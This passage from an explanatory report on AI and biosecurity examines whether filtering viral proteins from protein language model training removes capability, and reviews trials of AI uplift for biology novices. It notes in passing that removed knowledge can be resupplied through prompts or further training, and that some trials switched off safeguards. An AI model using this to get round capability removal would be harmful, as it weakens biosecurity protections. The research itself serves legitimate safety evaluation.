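| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
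| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter also removes nonviral proteins that share at least 30 percent of their amino acids with a viral protein over most of its length. There are about 1.9 million of these, more than four times the number of viral proteins.

Proteins this similar usually have a common ancestor, and they often fold and work in similar ways. A model that learns which amino acids can replace one another in a cellular protein has therefore learned part of what it needs to know about a viral relative, much as someone who reads Spanish can follow some Italian without having studied it. The cellular relatives are a kind of retained prerequisite, because they are harmless material that supports the removed ability. A filter for viruses alone leaves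 them in the training data, while the widest filter removes them too.

Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, also suggest that relatives matter. A model with 300 million parameters predicted about 5 percent of proteins from viruses that infect humans about as well as typical cellular proteins, and one with 6 billion parameters predicted about 17 percent that well. A few virus families accounted for much of the increase, while predictions for others hardly improved. Bigot and colleagues think the families that improved most may be those with relatives in cells. But the models had trained on some viral sequences, which could also explain the improvement. Maiwald and colleagues could measure the contribution of each because they removed the viruses first and then the relatives as well.

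### How much carries over

The table shows how much worse the filtered models did on viral proteins than unfiltered models of the same size. Loss here measures how badly a model predicts hidden amino acids.

| Parameters | Increase in loss without viruses | Further increase without relatives | Change in correlation for mutations without viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
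| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An increase in loss of 0.173 means the model typically gives the right amino acid a probability about 16 percent lower. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size.

Removing the relatives made a measurable difference to the larger models but not to the two smallest. Without either viruses or relatives, the largest model's loss was about 0.259 higher than the unfiltered model's. With the relatives left in, it was only 0.173 higher, so keeping them prevented about a third of this increase. The same calculation gives 14 percent for the model with 150 million parameters and 22 percent for the one with 650 million. Larger models therefore seem to benefit more from related proteins. A general shortage of training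 data can't explain the difference, because even the widest filter hardly affected predictions for non-viral proteins.

Cells carry some genes that originally came from viruses, so some of the relatives may be closer to copies of the removed material than to prerequisites for it. Part of what looks like transfer may therefore be incomplete removal, as when a filter for medical documents leaves medical remarks in articles about sport.

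The results for mutations show how much of the benefit of a larger model survives filtering. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 in the models trained without viruses:

share of the improvement that carried over = 0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

The 36 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones, with an interval of 96 to 103 percent. The 36 percent includes any help from the relatives, which were still in these models' training data.

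The other 64 percent of the improvement is the increase in the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. At the smallest size, the two were about equally good at predicting mutations in viral proteins, and at the largest, their scores differed by 0.124. As in Rathi and Radford's tests with medical text, the filtered models also improved with size, but more slowly. If the danger depends on how well a model performs rather than how it compares with an unfiltered one, a developer should also track the filtered model's own score as the model gets larger.

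The results from the narrower filters support the view that knowledge is separable. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only the virus families that infect humans raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 0.161. The narrower filters also had little effect on predictions for the families they left in. The models seem to have learned about each family mainly from its own sequences.

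### Ability that comes in degrees

In the algebra example from knowledge space theory, a student either has a prerequisite or lacks it. The prerequisites in a protein model are statistical patterns, many of which hold to some extent for all proteins. A model that has learned the general patterns already has some ability with viral proteins, and each more specific pattern adds a little. Relatives of the viral sequences therefore supply part of the ability and the viral sequences supply more, so the two are not like alternative clauses, either of which would be enough.

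Bigot and colleagues used perplexity to measure how typical different sequences are to a model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely amino acids the model is choosing between. For a model with 600 million parameters, the median was 3.2 for ordinary cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Shuffled and random sequences had even higher perplexity. Cellular proteins added to the database after the model's release had a median of only 5.3, so the model handled new cellular proteins fairly well. General patterns also carry over to viral proteins, but much less well. This model was trained on some viral sequences, but Bigot and colleagues found a similar pattern in ESM3-open, which was not.

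Knowledge of non-viral proteins may help predict some properties of viral proteins more than others. In the two largest models of Maiwald and colleagues, filtering harmed predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable less than predictions of how well it functions. This could be because stability depends mostly on physical forces that are the same in every protein, whereas many viral proteins have functions that cellular proteins lack. However, only six sets of viral measurements concerned stability, and those sets may simply have been easier to predict.

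On 18 sets of viral measurements, the largest unfiltered model had an average correlation of about 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the model trained without viruses or their relatives. The filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's correlation, but if mastery were defined as a correlation of at least 0.2, the filter would seem to have removed the ability.

This is at most a weak form of recomposition. A chatbot might work out a missing fact by reasoning from what it knows, but these models only apply patterns they have learned. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* also argues that predicting which amino acids are likely in a given context is different from inferring how a set of proteins evolved. The share that carried over is therefore weak evidence of how much a model that can reason would rebuild.

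When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on non-viral data alone, its predictions for viral proteins improved. The unfiltered model improved as well, and most of the gap remained. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance with few resources, but this resupplied the missing data rather than rebuilding the capability from what remained.

Brixi and colleagues found no sign of even partial transfer in Evo 2, whose predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this failure the filter caused. Evo 2 was also trained on DNA instead of amino acid sequences, which may affect what transfers from one organism to another.

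### Few measurements and one dominant group

Most of the damage that Maiwald and colleagues measured was to a single group of viral proteins. In the largest model trained without viral sequences, this group accounted for about 78 percent of the total increase in loss across groups with at least 20 test sequences. Six of the 31 sets of viral mutation measurements also came from this group, and they accounted for about half of the total decline in performance across all 31. The average decline was about 0.07 on the other 25 sets, compared with 0.124 overall. No other group had a decline clearly larger than expected by chance.

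This was also the group that the unfiltered models predicted best. If an unfiltered model has learned little from viral sequences, removing them makes little difference. A small gap between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore mean either that harmless proteins were a good substitute or that both models predicted poorly. ESM-2 models are weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so the second explanation is plausible for several groups. Bigot and colleagues single out the dominant group for its relatives in cells. Predictions for this group still suffered most from the removal of viral sequences, so the relatives were far from a complete substitute.

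The estimate of 36 percent is imprecise because it is based on only 31 sets of measurements. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. They stopped training after less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2. The gap in loss was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have widened it.

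None of these scores measures a dangerous capability. A model that ranks mutations more accurately may save a researcher some experiments, but it does not make a virus or supply the skills needed to work with one. A fall in correlation from 0.26 to 0.14 could make a large difference or almost none to someone relying on the model. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk.

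## Novices with AI help: measured uplift in biology

Removing a capability is meant to limit what people can do with a model, and tests of the model alone don't measure that. Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing how people perform with and without AI models. In biology, the results depend heavily on the kind of task. In a study of computer-based tasks from February 2026, AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 percent. In a laboratory trial published the same month, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than novices with only the internet. The models in both studies had their knowledge intact, so the results don't show how much a model would help after a removal.

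### What the control group has

To measure uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Both attempt the same task, and the uplift is the difference in their results. Without a control group, a good result from people using a model is weak evidence that the model helped, because they might have done as well with a search engine.

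Measured uplift depends on what the control group can use. Suppose 20 percent of people complete a task with the internet alone and 30 percent complete it with the internet and a model, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If both groups also get a good manual and 40 percent of each complete the task, the uplift is zero, although the model is the same.

Something similar may have happened in the computer-based study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models did better than the control group on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, they scored 53 percent and the control group scored 58 percent. The researchers had given both groups the main published paper on the subject for this set. They think this removed the need to search the literature, where the models would have helped most. An omission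 in the instructions and some refusals by the models may also have affected the result.

The internet keeps changing, and search engines now often show answers written by AI. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. The uplift from a new model would look much smaller if it were measured against a person who already uses last year's model.

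The participants' skill matters too, but it is not clear who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most in the subjects the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at noticing mistakes in those subjects. Two months later, Anthropic reported that users with more expertise got more out of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, in chemistry tests.

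### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an early trial by the research organisation RAND. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to test whether chatbots helped them plan an attack (Walsh, 2024, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). It concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

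OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which came from people with the model. Average scores were higher with the model, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

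OpenAI had about 25 people in each condition, so it could have detected only very large effects. The experts also used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts' larger gain may therefore have come from the model they used rather than from their knowledge of biology.

Walsh warned at the time that neither study was conclusive, and models have improved greatly since. Both trials also tested only what people could write down. OpenAI noted that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

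### Planning trials at Anthropic

Anthropic has since run longer trials in which people write detailed plans. In one trial described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to complete the task. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials from that period showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to activate stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

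In a trial published in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure that other scientists had already published. Each participant had 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
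| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had to fit the 16 hours into three days instead of four. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

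The model did about as well alone as with a biologist. The biologists therefore seem to have corrected few of its mistakes on average, although they knew far more biology than a novice would.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a defensive exercise on protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models, and all six pairs could use Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than all three pairs with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

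This is weak evidence because, even if both kinds of pair were equally good, pairs without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. More importantly, no pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much of an advantage the specialists would otherwise have had. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI instead of 16 hours, but nobody measured this. Anthropic reports significant uplift in a separate chemistry trial that had a control group, but only seven chemists had the model and three did not.

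Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes newer results from Anthropic's November 2026 system card. Graders estimated that work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, which suggests that a model can save someone weeks of work and still leave them with a plan that would probably fail.

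Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic based this overall judgement on several kinds of evidence. In the June document, it had acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had reached this level, and had applied the safeguards anyway. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants.

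### Novices at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues, a project of the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours. People in the control condition could search the internet but not use AI models.

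Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

5 percent accuracy: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

18 percent accuracy: 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.220

The second number is about 4.2 times the first, although 18 percent is only 3.6 times 5 percent. Novices with models answered correctly about three and a half times as often as those without. They were still wrong more than four times out of five, partly because many questions gave no credit unless the participant picked every correct statement in a list.

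The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On one set, the novices averaged 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI model, so these results do not show how the two groups would compare if both had models.

Models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of questions, models scored 49 percent alone, while novices using models scored 25 percent. On another, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some novices rejected correct answers. The clearest exception was a set of short-answer questions on which novices scored 28 percent and the best model 21 percent. However, a few participants had found questions from that set online, so the result is weak evidence that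 novices can improve on a model's answers.

The same researchers found that 89.6 percent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This finding is about safeguards such as refusals, not the removal of knowledge.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests of laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was not clear whether a novice could use such a model to do the laboratory work itself.

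*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each of five tasks as often as they liked.

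Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group, and the people who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, one of which was cell culture, or growing living cells.

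| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main measure, five participants succeeded in the control group and four in the group with models. The difference in cell culture just missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. People with models also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

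Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even made success slightly less likely. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The participants' partial progress is stronger evidence of some benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

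The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main measure. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the group with AI help would complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why written tests and laboratory work can disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the different results of the two 2026 studies. If models had helped with the core laboratory tasks as much as they did with the computer-based ones, about 17 of the 77 participants should have completed them, but only four did. The results rule out an effect of that size fairly well, though not a smaller one.

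A practical project can fail at any of its steps, so help with one step may hardly change the final result. Suppose 10 percent of people can do everything after cell culture, with or without a model. Raising the success rate for cell culture from 55 to 69 percent then raises the share who finish the project from 5.5 to 6.9 percent, which is about one more person in a group of 77. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, so the same help would clearly raise the score.

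Experts also write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to give useful advice, and recognise whether that advice makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference is one reason models that beat experts on tests helped novices so little.

The novices sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using the models lost confidence in them, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

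Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the records for one of the tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method at a computer. Hands-on work had seemed to be the main obstacle, because in the original analysis 56 of the participants with models had requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task.

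The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempts. The 12 successes are 41 percent of these 29, and 21 percent of the original 56. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

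Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, so a trial with newer models might find more uplift. Their finding also shows that laboratory failures don't always come from poor manual skill, since a project can go wrong at the computer before the lab work starts.

The trial left out some difficulties that a person working alone would face. Participants did not have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they also could not ask a friend or study the subject between sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

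### Skills that no text contains

Some practical skills are hard to put into words. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such tacit knowledge was crucial to making nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers, who relied on judgement gained through experience. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of this knowledge would disappear even if every document survived, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of it.

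Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, applies a similar argument to AI and biology, noting that people learn laboratory skills by working with a mentor rather than by reading. In terms of knowledge space theory, this means that some prerequisites of a practical task aren't in any text. A model can't learn them from its training data, so a developer can't protect anyone by removing them from the model.

Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle for a novice whether or not a developer has removed anything from the model. It does not stop a technician who has the manual skills and lacks only the written knowledge. A removal might affect the technician more than the novice, who would probably fail anyway, so results from novices may not apply to everyone who might use a model.

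In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. After more than two years, they had a design on paper that experts judged credible. But the physicists had doctorates, and experienced staff told them how their proposed experiments would have turned out. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test the practical skills needed to make one.

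In reply to the tacit-knowledge argument, Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology can already pass on some skills that used to require a teacher. The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group completed cell culture, which researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people can learn some practical skills by watching.

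AI models could help novices more than videos do, because a video can't answer questions. A novice can send a model a photograph, ask what went wrong and return with the result of the next attempt. This may help with visual skills, such as recognising unhealthy cells, but it is less likely to help with manual skills, where the novice may know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it.

The laboratory trial gives little direct evidence for this kind of coaching. About 60 percent of the participants with models uploaded images, but those who uploaded more did not succeed more often at cell culture. The images may still have helped, since people in trouble may have asked for help more often. The models of 2025 may also have been poor at reading the images.

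OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests these abilities directly with 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. Everyday laboratory work produces unclear images and conflicting observations, which are rarer in the figures scientists choose for their papers. The tasks test only the models, so a high score would not prove that a novice could act on their advice.

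Even professional scientists seem to benefit less from AI in the laboratory than in their desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found this difference among researchers, although they use AI a great deal. Professionals already have most of the manual skills, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Experiments also take time, even with good advice.

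### Models with their knowledge intact

No developer removed the relevant knowledge from a model for these trials. In several, the researchers only switched off refusals or other safeguards so that participants could get more out of the model. The results show how much a capable model helps people who already have the internet, not how much it would help after the knowledge was removed. None of the trials compared people using a model without the relevant knowledge, people using the same model with that knowledge intact, and people using neither.

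The existing trials suggest a rough limit on what removal can achieve. If an intact model adds nothing to what people can do with the internet, removing its knowledge will not protect anyone from those people. If the model raises their success rate by 12 percentage points, as in the computer-based study, removal can prevent at most that increase, assuming the altered model does not leave people worse off than the internet alone. Removal would prevent less if much of the help came from general biology, clear explanations or reasoning, which the developer wants to keep.

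This limit applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. A 2026 model might give much better help, so removing a capability from it could achieve more than the trial's small effect suggests. Developers also cannot judge the effect of a removal by checking single answers, because individually harmless answers can add up to a harmful whole.

People with internet access could also find some of the missing material online and put it in an altered model's prompt. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues were able to use information supplied this way. If these people then did as well as people with an intact model, the reason could be resupply from the internet rather than recomposition from the knowledge that remained.
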